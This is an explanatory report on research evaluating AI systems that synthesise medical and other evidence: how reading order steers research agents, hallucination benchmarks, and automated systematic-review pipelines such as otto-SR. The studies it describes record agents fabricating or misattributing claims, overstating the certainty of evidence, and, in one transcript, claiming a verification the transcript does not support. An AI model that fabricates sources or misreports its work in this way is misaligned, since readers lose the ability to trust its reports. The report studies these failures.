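Some errors are debatable because the annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. One question was whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs. None of the three trials found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but one did in secondary analyses. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which is defensible but was counted as wrong.

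Other errors, such as the impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, are mistakes regardless of expert opinion. DeepSeek V3 made another when asked whether the risk of cholera is higher or lower after two doses of a vaccine, with or without a booster, than after a placebo. It ignored the placebo and answered "higher", because the risk was higher after two doses alone than after two doses and a booster.

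Free-text conclusions are even harder to grade. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors checked whether Cochrane reviews supported, contradicted or did not address statements written by models. They agreed on only 69 percent of the statements, so small differences between models on such tests mean little. But the models' tendency to avoid calling an effect uncertain is too consistent to come from random disagreement between the doctors. This tendency may partly reflect a looser standard of evidence than Cochrane's, but it would still mislead a reader who expects Cochrane's standard.

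### Newer models and the wording of certainty

Newer models are not necessarily much better at judging evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 outperformed the much smaller GPT-4o mini by only 2 to 6 percent on questions about systematic reviews, and both models were weak at classifying the quality of evidence.

The most recent results come from *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026). In October, four open-weight agents, including Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Super, searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. A language model graded the answers, and physicians have not yet checked the grading criteria.

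The agents got the direction of the effect wrong in only 3 to 7 percent of runs, but they had usually found the Cochrane review itself. Their most common error was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19 to 33 percent of runs. In 78 percent of those answers the wording was too strong, such as "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. Nearly all the answers with mismatched wording also gave a certainty rating close to the review's, but a reader who saw only an overstated conclusion would come away too confident.

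Gumus also tested the agents on 40 of the questions with the Cochrane reviews hidden and the search limited to evidence available to the reviewers. Average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, partly because 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 17 of the failed answers and found that 10 understated the certainty of the evidence and two overstated it. The sample is small, but it suggests agents working without a finished review may be too cautious rather than too confident.

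## How early finds steer research agents

The models in the MedEvidence test were given their studies, but a research agent has to find its own. It plans a search, runs it, reads some of the results, summarizes what it learned and uses the summary to plan the next search. It repeats these steps until it decides it has enough, then writes the report. What it reads first can therefore affect what it looks for next and when it stops.

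Suppose an agent is researching how exercise classes affect older adults' risk of falling, and the first report it opens finds that balance classes prevent falls. It then searches for "benefits of balance training for older adults", which returns more favorable reports. It stops after the fourth report without searching for injuries, so it misses a trial in the same database in which tired participants stumbled on the way home. The agent may cite all four reports correctly, so a citation check would not catch the omission.

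Parts of this pattern appeared earlier, when the agents in *MetaSyn* kept retrieving the same few articles and GPT-5-mini often answered too soon. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for reports that ignored contradictions between sources or relied too heavily on early or prominent ones. It flagged 10 of 100 reports by an agent running on GPT-5 and 23 of 100 by one running on Step-3.5-Flash. These counts don't show that reading order caused the problem. Testing that would require changing only the order.

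### The same documents in a different order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They gave each question a fixed pool of documents and scored every document from −1 to 1. For questions from MS2, a dataset of medical systematic reviews, a study's score is the probability that it found a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it found a significant decrease. A study that found no difference scores close to 0. The scores ignore effect size.

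The pool's average direction is the plain average of all its documents' scores, while the opened average includes only the documents the agent read. If six of ten documents score 0.5 and the other four score −0.5, the pool average is 0.1. If the agent opens three of the positive documents and one of the negative ones, the opened average is 0.25, which indicates stronger support than the full pool does.

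The team ran each search twice, first with the studies on one side of the question ranked at the top, then with those on the other side. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched pools of about 16 studies for four rounds on each of 200 questions. Reversing the order changed the average result of the studies the models opened by a mean of 0.24. For a search that reads four studies, that is about the same as replacing one study that found no difference with one that found a clear increase.

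The shift was only about 0.04 on another 200 MS2 questions, but it was much larger on PERSPECTRUM, a set of disputed claims with documents for and against each. There the team ran Open Deep Research on Qwen2.5-32B and replaced its web search with a search of a fixed pool. After two documents, the opened average differed by 0.58 between the two orders.

Both runs in each pair started with the same query. By the fourth search, 64 percent of the pairs had different queries and 75 percent had read different series of documents. Since the model always gave the same response to the same input, the queries must have diverged because of what the agent had read.

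The setup probably accounts for part of the 0.58. The model wrote the queries, but a program drew the documents at random, favoring higher-ranked ones by an amount the team chose. An agent that picks its own documents might favor higher-ranked ones either more or less strongly.

Longer searches partly offset the influence of early finds. In a PERSPECTRUM test with up to ten rounds, the gap between the opened average and the pool average fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.41 after ten. But the search tool favored the same side throughout, and reversing the order still changed the opened average by 0.96, almost half the scale.

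Xiao and colleagues also tested the choice of documents and the choice of when to stop separately, by replacing each in turn with a neutral rule (picking documents at random, or stopping after exactly ten rounds). They repeated every search three times. The effect of document choice on a given question had a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the effect of stopping. Repeating a search would therefore average out much of the error from stopping early, but much less of the error from choosing one-sided documents.

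### Whether the order changes the answer

An agent's conclusion may differ from the average of the documents it opened, because the agent could notice that its sources are one-sided and allow for it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, therefore measured final answers. In November they tested ten models on invented worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents. The first page of search results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. An agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open one document.

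Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 had too many missing responses for a clear result.

When the models received all the evidence in one prompt, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. (The small effect that Naphade found within a single prompt came from an older model.) The difference suggests that order matters more when a model has to search. However, the comparison isn't exact, because the searching agents saw only short snippets until they used a call to open a document.

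The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43 percent of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs but gave the wrong answer in 69 percent of them. Reading more would probably help Opus 5 here, but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

A user's suggestion can also steer a search. In a test with eight tool calls, a wrong hypothesis from the user lowered accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. One reason was that their searches changed, and the share of runs that found any contrary evidence fell by 41 points for Sol and 55.5 for Luna. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points of accuracy even though its searches found contrary evidence as often as before, and Opus 5 lost none.

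Records of past work had a similar influence. After a log of ten unsuccessful searches, Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to change its strategy than after a neutral log of the same length, and Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely. The effects may differ in size in real research, because these worlds are far smaller than a real literature and agents with three tool calls have little chance to recover from a bad start.

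Commercial agents can also build on a bad source in realistic tasks. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) fed documents that supported false conclusions to Gemini Deep Research and two open-source agents. The agents sometimes adopted those conclusions, although other models consistently recognized the documents as misleading when asked to check them separately. Checks before and after the research made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

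### A correction for one-sided reading

Xiao and colleagues propose a method, CESS, for estimating the pool average from the few documents an agent read. It resembles weighting a survey in which some groups were easier to reach than others.

Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool, and the average of these predictions is the starting estimate. The method then compares the actual score of each opened document with its prediction. It gives the error less weight if the agent was likely to pick that document, and more weight if the agent was unlikely to pick it. The estimate is

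m̄ + (λ/K) × the sum of (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

where m̄ is the average prediction, Y and m are an opened document's actual and predicted scores, N is the size of the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. The probability that the agent would pick this document at this point is p, and the probability that the search would last this long is s. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to keep. If the result is below −1 or above 1, the method moves it to the nearest limit.

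Suppose the pool has ten documents, the average prediction is 0.1 and the agent always opens two documents, so s is 1. The first document has a predicted score of 0.2 and an actual score of 1. The agent had a 40 percent chance of picking it, four times its chance in a random draw, so the error of 0.8 counts as 0.2. The second has a predicted score of 0.2 and an actual score of −0.4. The agent had only a 5 percent chance of picking it, half its chance in a random draw, so the error of −0.6 counts as −1.2.

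The average of 0.2 and −1.2 is −0.5. Adding 55 percent of this correction, about the share that the team used on MS2, changes the estimate from 0.1 to −0.175. The average of the opened documents would have been 0.3. The second document has such a large effect because it represents others that the ranking pushed down. The method keeps only part of the correction because one unlikely document can change the estimate this much.

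On MS2, CESS reduced the effect of reversing the order from 0.24 to 0.15, and the average distance to the pool average from 0.174 to 0.158. With Open Deep Research, it reduced the effect of order from 0.58 to 0.07 and the distance from 0.57 to 0.23.

Most of the gain with Open Deep Research came from the predictions. Without any of the documents the agent had read, they came within 0.24 of the pool average, and they don't depend on the order in which the agent reads documents. On MS2, the predictions alone did worse than the plain average of the documents the agent opened. In the ten-round test, a much simpler method than CESS moved the average of the opened documents three quarters of the way toward the typical result on other questions. It came within 0.24 of the pool average, compared with 0.31 for CESS.

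The team also compared CESS with simple shrinkage in 28 settings. When the two methods were equally accurate, CESS depended less on the order in ten settings and never depended on it more. But when they depended equally on the order, CESS was more accurate in three settings and less accurate in ten.

CESS also requires a pool of documents fixed in advance and a log of the probability of picking each document at every step, which most people don't have. The open web has no fixed pool. If an agent always opens the top result, most documents have a probability of zero, and the method can give only a range, whose width is twice the share of documents the agent could not have reached. In a simulation with fixed choices, the agent could reach only 3.6 percent of the documents on average, so the range would cover about 1.93 of the 2 points on the scale. For now, the method is more useful to developers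 who test agents on closed collections than to readers of a finished report.

Even a perfect estimate would reflect only what is in the pool, and a simple average of the pool still double counts any trial that appears in several reports.

### False claims and neglected evidence in six agents

An agent can also misdirect its own research with a claim that appears in none of its sources. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims throughout the research loop as well as in the final report. Their test, DeepHalluBench, covers five commercial agents from 2025 and an open-source agent from Salesforce. It appeared in January 2026, and the figures here are from a later revision.

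The team chose the 100 queries because they provoke errors. It ran two other agents on 322 candidate queries and kept the 75 that produced the worst error scores, taking 25 from each of three existing sets. It then added 25 unanswerable questions, each made by changing a detail in an answerable one. The results therefore show how agents fail on queries chosen to provoke errors, but they overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

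A fabricated claim has no support in anything the agent retrieved. A misattributed claim cites a document that doesn't support it, although another retrieved document does. To measure neglect, the team grouped similar passages, ranked the groups by relevance and penalized agents for skipping relevant groups while using less relevant ones. A neglect score of 0 means no such skipping, and a score of 1 is close to the worst possible.

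| Agent | Fabricated claims (%) | Misattributed claims (%) | Neglect score | Planned actions built on earlier false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | not measurable |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Fabricated and misattributed claims together made up 22 to 32 percent of each agent's claims. Salesforce's neglect score may be low because its agent searched more narrowly and so retrieved less evidence that it could neglect.

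The automated checker was right 87.3 percent of the time on a separate set of scientific claims, so its error rate is about as high as the fabrication rates. But its instructions were to accept doubtful claims, which would tend to lower the fabrication rates.

### Whether early errors compound

Zhan and colleagues name propagation, in which later steps build on earlier false claims, as a main cause of failure. Yet by their count, only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of planned actions built on a false claim, for example by searching for more work by an author who doesn't exist. The count covers only actions. A separate analysis also linked false claims to each other if a language model judged that the later one followed from the earlier one.

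That analysis covers only three agents, because the others don't show enough of their intermediate work. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had fewer early sources of error and more errors late in the run.

The 57 percent is weak evidence that early errors do more damage. If two errors occur at random points in a run and the analysis links them, the earlier one will fall in the first third of the run 56 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)²). The figure also doesn't show how many errors belong to chains. Some links may be repetition, as when the final report restates a false claim from the agent's notes, and in others both claims may come from the same misleading page. The analysis therefore shows that related errors recur during a run, but not that early errors cause many new ones.

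The low rate for actions doesn't rule out serious harm, however. In 20 runs that annotators checked by hand, the agents took about 155 actions per run, so a rate of 0.2 to 1.8 percent amounts to 0.3 to 2.8 actions per run. Even one such action can determine what the agent searches for afterward.

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used fewer passages from later searches, which they call an anchor effect. Agents tended to neglect more of what they retrieved late in the run, even when the documents became more relevant. This fits the experiments on document order, but the team did not change the order. Agents may also need less from later searches because they already have the main facts. In Salesforce's agent, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 hardly changed the share of used material that came from early in the run (38.9 and 39.4 percent, on 20 queries), so a stronger model may not be enough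 to remove the pattern.

Their evidence that agents prefer repeated material, which they call homogeneity bias, is weaker. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents used 16.4 percent of the small groups and 25.6 percent of the large ones. But a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to be counted. If a single passage had a 16.4 percent chance of being used, a group of two independent passages would have a 30 percent chance, which is already higher than the rate observed for large groups. The gap could therefore appear without any preference for repetition.

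A better test of compounding is to plant an error and see what follows. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) corrupted the evidence at one step of an agent's run and let the agent continue. The agents ran on models that included Claude Haiku 4.5. Later searches can repair such an error, so finding an early mistake in a finished log doesn't prove that it caused the wrong answer. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, two diagnostic methods located errors planted at the second or third step only 25 to 48 percent of the time, even though both methods had access to the correct answer.

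Many errors also first appear late in the process. *Who Is the Agent to Blame?*, also from August 2026, traced the errors in final reports by AI-Q, a system in which a main agent coordinates several others. It attributed 84.7 percent of them to the main agent rather than to mistakes passed on by the other agents. Most of the main agent's errors were in citations. But tracing errors sentence by sentence can't reveal that a whole report is one-sided.

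### Where the first harmful error occurs

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (June 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues examined 2,790 transcripts, the full logs of what agents said and did during a task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered 465 short questions in each of two agent systems. The team divided every transcript into segments, such as a search or a decision. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts confirmed or rejected them. An error counted only if it affected the path to the answer, so a bad guess that the agent later dropped did not count.

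Harmful errors appeared in 97.3 percent of the failed runs and 36.9 percent of the successful ones. These figures imply that about a quarter of the runs with a harmful error still ended with the right answer. In one such run, the agent correctly named an essay about the Crimean War but said it had verified that the author gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad, although the transcript did not support this claim.

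In failed runs, the first harmful error tended to come either near the beginning or near the end. An error near the end has few later steps to affect, so compounding can't explain those failures. Errors appeared in 2.9 percent of the search segments, 60.5 percent of the segments in which the agent made a decision, and 51.8 percent of those in which it wrote its final answer. Part of this gap follows from how errors were defined, since a search rarely commits the agent to anything. The experts also saw the right answer while labeling, which may have made errors in failed runs easier to find.

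Anchoring on one candidate was less common than gaps in the evidence, but runs with it were more likely to fail. One question asked for the total points in a snooker match that met a long list of conditions. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel before checking most of the conditions, then searched for details about that match and its referee. For the condition about the year the losing player turned professional, it used Zhao's year, although Zhao had won. It never went back to look for another match.

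The experts marked four of the eight segments in this transcript as errors, and all four came from the first choice. Most of the simpler automated checkers flagged only the mix-up between winner and loser. The best checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a procedure the team designed, found the first harmful error in 24.1 percent of 1,000 transcripts with errors, and in 12 percent of the harder transcripts.

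Helping agents reverse early choices may prevent some of these failures. *DeepRewind* (September 2026) describes an addition to Open Deep Research that revises earlier decisions when new evidence contradicts them. The addition reduced premature commitments, such as accepting a claim or drafting a conclusion too soon, by 59.1 percent. But the share of expected insights the agent found rose by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the omissions on those tasks probably had other causes.

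## Automated reviews reported to match or beat human reviewers

A research agent decides what to search for next based on what it has just read. An automated review pipeline gives the model much less freedom because people set the question and eligibility rules beforehand, and the software puts every candidate record through the same steps. The best reported results for AI synthesis come from these pipelines. In a screening test, the best-known pipeline, otto-SR, kept 96.7 percent of the eligible studies, while human researchers kept 81.7 percent.

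### How otto-SR works and how its developers tested it

In otto-SR, a person runs the literature search and uploads the records. The developers' web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the remaining steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts each paper into structured text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model, extracts the data. These models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

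Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, led the project and first posted its results in June 2025. The latest version of the paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports four tests. In the first, otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five published reviews. The original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts served as the answer key. otto-SR missed 3.3 percent of the eligible studies and wrongly kept 2.1 percent of the ineligible ones. The human researchers missed 18.3 percent and wrongly kept 1.9 percent.

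The second test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, about nine per study. otto-SR extracted 93.1 percent of them correctly, and the humans 79.7 percent. If errors were independent, otto-SR would have extracted all nine correctly in about 52 percent of studies, and the humans in about 13 percent. The team checked the original reviews' data for this test through blinded adjudication, in which the people settling a dispute don't know who gave which answer. *meta-pipe* cautions that the evaluation also used a language model as a judge.

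The third test was to rate how likely each of 345 studies was to have results biased by its design. Agreement with the adjudicated ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for randomized trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on this task. ChatGPT-o3 scored 0.30 on the same scale and recognized only 46 percent of the high-risk trials. Its agreement with people also depended on which people rated the trials, so part of the difference may come from whose ratings each paper treated as correct.

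### Who the human reviewers were

The humans compared with otto-SR were graduate-level researchers who repeated parts of other people's reviews. The screening test treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so those reviewers would score 100 percent. The test therefore shows that otto-SR reproduced the original decisions better than newly recruited screeners did.

Human screeners also missed many eligible studies in other evaluations. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, humans found at most 77.5 percent of the eligible studies among 800 records from Cochrane reviews. Cao (2024) found that experienced reviewers identified 75.1 percent of eligible studies on average, with individual results from 44.1 to 100 percent. Humans also make mistakes when extracting data, as seen in about two thirds of published meta-analyses.

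With a range that wide, the result of a comparison can depend on which humans the model is compared with. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* compared models with both a solo expert and a trained team, and warns that different training or a different way of settling disagreements could have changed the human scores. People also disagree about which records are eligible. For *ReviewPilot* (2026), two annotators independently labeled 87 biomedical records, and GPT-6 Luna agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. On 90 records about human-computer interaction, the model's agreement with one annotator was higher than the agreement between the two annotators, and its agreement with the other was lower.

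otto-SR probably does screen better than typical trained reviewers. The evidence doesn't show that it beats the most careful teams.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

In the fourth test, otto-SR redid and updated a whole issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026, says this took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods, and calls the performance "superhuman". The newest abstract drops "superhuman" and the two-day figure. It adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy, but the two days may not include that work.

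The two days also leave out much of what a review team does. In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025), a *Nature* news report, Justin Clark of Bond University objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyze the data or write up the results. The otto-SR team has since added risk-of-bias ratings.

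otto-SR found 114 eligible studies in the 12 reviews, where the original authors had included 64. Most of the gain came from a few reviews. The 2025 abstract gives a median of two extra studies per review, so the six reviews that gained least can account for at most 12 of the roughly 50 additions. That abstract describes the additions as studies the original authors had probably missed, but some may be newer than the original searches.

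The published counts are slightly inconsistent. A second page by the developers, Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), reports that otto-SR found all 64 original studies and 54 more, for a total of 118. The paper also gives a median of zero wrongly excluded studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. By the usual formula for quartiles, this means that otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three.

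The new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and the result of a third no longer significant. This can happen even when the estimate changes little, because doubling the number of equally precise studies can narrow the confidence interval by 29 percent. Two people verified the data behind these three changes, so the changes came from a model and human reviewers working together.

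### Why otto-SR keeps studies that MetaSyn's systems lose

GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, yet in *MetaSyn* it left out about half of the right studies. Scoring explains only a little of the difference between the *MetaSyn* and otto-SR results. otto-SR's score covers only studies among the records it received, while *MetaSyn* also counts studies that the search missed. Excluding those studies raises the best *MetaSyn* score from 51.2 to about 56 percent, still 41 points below otto-SR's.

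The table compares five systems. The recall figures for otto-SR, MetaRigor and Llama 3.1 come from different reviews than those in *MetaSyn*, so they can be compared only roughly.

| System | Screening model | Records judged at a time | Text available to the model | Right studies kept, of those supplied or found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | GPT-4.1 | 1 | abstract and full text | 96.7 |
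| Recall-first prompts | Llama 3.1 | 1 | title and abstract | 90–100 |
| MetaRigor | GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 | abstract, then full text | 88 |
| *MetaSyn*, one pass | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | titles and abstracts | about 56 |
| *MetaSyn*, ProtoMA | GPT-5.4 | 1 | first 500 characters of abstract | 49 |

A pipeline that judges records one at a time has to give an answer for each, whereas a model that reads 200 abstracts and then writes a report can leave out a study without deciding that it is ineligible. But ProtoMA also judged records one at a time and still missed half of the studies it should have included. Separate decisions are therefore not enough to prevent missed studies, at least when the model writes its own eligibility rules and sees only the start of each abstract.

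Instructions about doubtful cases may matter more. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* describes an August 2026 test in which researchers refined their prompts on a few example studies, prioritizing recall. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then kept at least 90 percent of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, although both are older than any model in *MetaSyn*. Qwen 2.5 kept between 77 and 89 percent. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports a refined prompt that kept every study included in the final review while sparing reviewers about 80 percent of the screening.

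High recall is easier to achieve when wrong inclusions carry little penalty. In the Cochrane study of model ensembles, six models from 2023 and 2024 screened 119,695 records, and the best combinations of model and prompt found 76 to 100 percent of the eligible studies. But only 0.4 to 9.6 percent of the records they kept were eligible, so a person would have to read 10 to 250 records to find each eligible one. The task in *MetaSyn* was to produce a finished list, and 71 to 77 percent of the articles on the one-pass lists were correct.

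otto-SR was much stricter than those ensembles, since it wrongly kept only about 680 of its 32,357 records. Access to full texts probably helped, because a system can keep a doubtful abstract and reject the paper later. Xie and colleagues also had MetaRigor check full texts.

None of these tests changed one feature while holding the others fixed. Running otto-SR on the *MetaSyn* questions would help, but according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, the developers had not released the system publicly as of 2026.

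### When a close estimate is luck

AutoSynthesis, Taherinezhad and colleagues' pipeline, is assessed mainly on its final number. It ran on GPT-5.4-mini in July 2026 and finished a meta-analysis in about half an hour, for about $1.50. Its pooled estimate came within 0.12 Hedges' g of human researchers' estimate.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales can go into one average:

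g = [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)] × (difference between the group averages) / (pooled standard deviation)

where N is the number of people in both groups together. Suppose one group averages 75 points on a test and the other 70, with a standard deviation of 10. The raw difference is 0.5 standard deviations. With ten people in each group, the factor in brackets is 0.958 and g is 0.48. The factor corrects for the tendency of small studies to overstate the standardized difference.

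If outcomes follow a bell curve, the human estimate of 0.020 puts the average person who read a model's persuasive message at the 51st percentile of the comparison group, and the pipeline's 0.143 puts that person at the 56th. Taherinezhad and colleagues write that the two estimates largely overlap when their margins of error are considered. But the human confidence interval runs from −0.048 to 0.093 and the pipeline's starts at 0.059, so the overlap covers only about a quarter of the narrower interval.

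A pooled estimate is a weighted average, so very different sets of studies can produce the same one. If every study measures the same true effect, almost any selection gives a similar estimate, and a close match is weak evidence that the system chose well. When the true effects differ, two selections match only if the differences happen to average out.

Across the persuasion studies, AutoSynthesis found an average effect of −0.018 for health messages, 0.182 for political messages and 0.331 for general persuasion. The health results alone, less than half of the evidence, would have given an average within 0.04 of the human estimate, much closer than the full set did. A program that always answered zero would have come within 0.02.

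The pipeline's estimate didn't depend on any single study, but it could still depend on the mix of subjects. Comparing the two reviews study by study is a better check, but with only seven matched effect sizes, even their correlation of 0.69 is not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

The comparison also needs a finished human review. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* proposed judging tools by their effect on a review's result, but it advises against using that measure to optimize models, because nobody knows the result until the review is complete. The detailed results for AutoSynthesis cover only one human review, whose lead author also helped build the pipeline. Taherinezhad and colleagues recommend AutoSynthesis mainly for updating good existing reviews, in which experts have already settled the methods.

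### A review that updates itself

AutoAnalysis was designed to keep a review up to date as new studies appear. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used the system to ask when people and generative AI do better together than apart. They had published a conventional meta-analysis of a similar question in 2024. The system uses GPT-6.1 Sol to screen abstracts and GPT-6 Astra to read the papers and extract the results. At each update, it looks up every paper that cites an included paper or is cited by one.

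By October 26, 2026, it had screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to full-text review and included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The 2024 review had found 0.64 and −0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies, and the earlier one covered mostly older kinds of AI, so their agreement doesn't test the pipeline's accuracy.

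The system keeps a table with one row for every candidate paper, recording its origin, the date it was added, the screening and inclusion decisions with the reason for each, and whether extraction succeeded. If a study is missing from the results, a reader with access to this table can see whether the search missed it or a model rejected it, and why. None of the reports by the *MetaSyn* research agents gave readers this information.

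Recorded decisions can still be wrong, and the checks so far are small. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves and had Claude Fable 5.1, which is from a different company than the models in the pipeline, check 30 more per stage. Claude's judgments matched 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, almost 10 percent of all papers could still contain errors.

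Samples of this size are weakest at detecting wrongly dropped studies. The system rejected 13,092 records at screening. If 2 percent of those were eligible, it lost about 262 papers, and the 420 it kept are 62 percent of the eligible total. A random sample of 30 screening decisions would include about 25 rejections, and at that 2 percent error rate there is a 60 percent chance that all 25 would be correct. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits and note that models from different families may make similar errors.

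### High scores and missing safeguards

Most published tests of AI in systematic reviews report good performance. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), examined 229 of these studies, which contained 440 evaluations. In 64.8 percent of the evaluations, the original researchers claimed that the model was better than a comparator, and in 47.5 percent they claimed that it was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications.

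Developers should set aside the test data before they start adjusting their prompts. If they adjust prompts while looking at the test results, the final score partly reflects how well the prompt fits those particular reviews. For all but one of the evaluations (99.8 percent), the studies did not report setting the data aside first.

The effect can be large when a review has few eligible studies. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on a review with 20 eligible studies, and each prompt finds 85 percent of eligible studies on average. If the prompts' misses are independent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one prompt finds all 20. The team could then report 100 percent recall for a prompt that would miss an average of 15 percent of the studies in future reviews. Real prompts tend to miss the same studies, which reduces the inflation.

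A team may have used a safeguard without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues rated 60.6 percent of their assessments as low risk of bias. But readers usually can't check whether it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting model details and 0.12 for protocol information. Cao and David Moher, two of the people behind otto-SR, coauthored this critical survey.

### What review organizations require

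In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, known as RAISE. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, the statement allows AI but holds reviewers responsible for the output and calls for rigorous testing of any tool before reviewers use it. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote the statement, said that reviewers need to validate a tool in the specific review where they plan to use it, adding, "We don’t have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out".

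By that standard, otto-SR's score on five other reviews would not be enough to justify using it in a sixth. But a single review often has too few studies for a convincing test. The 12 Cochrane reviews originally included about five studies each. Even if a tool finds all five, its true recall could be as low as 55 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A tool would have to find all of about 59 eligible studies to show that it misses no more than 5 percent. Farhad Shokraneh, who specializes in systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the guidance tells people what to do "without telling them how to do it".

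Cochrane requires its authors to acknowledge the technologies they used, according to its *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*. PRISMA, the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews, asks for separate counts of the records excluded by a tool and by a person, as *ReviewPilot* notes. With those counts, readers can at least see how much of the selection depended on a model.

Cochrane is preparing its own comparison of AI tools with human-only work. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August. It covers screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. The team plans to run the tools within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, which should supply more eligible studies than any one review could. According to Cochrane's slides on the design, the team will drop a tool early if even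 the most optimistic estimate of its performance falls short of what the most demanding quarter of users expect.

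## Summaries of incident logs and case records

When review pipelines screen research papers, they depend on abstracts that point to the main result. Incident logs and case records seldom have such a guide. A software log is a stream of time-stamped lines that programs write as they run, and most lines record routine events. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on analyzing logs with language models, notes that the events most useful for diagnosing a failure are often rare or hard to find among background messages. About two thirds of the reviewed work deals with detecting anomalies or sorting log lines into types, while research on summarizing logs is recent and much scarcer.

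### Ninety synthetic outages

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a large log into an account of what went wrong. The test, from October, has 90 synthetic logs averaging 56,000 lines each, and the team ran 14 models on it.

Real logs of outages are expensive to collect, so the team started from 289 public reports that engineers had written after real failures. GPT-5.2 picked the 90 with the most detail. For each one, it wrote a structured description of the system's parts, the log lines each part can write, and how those lines change from normal operation through the trigger to the later phases of the failure. If the report lacked a detail, GPT-5.2 filled in a plausible one.

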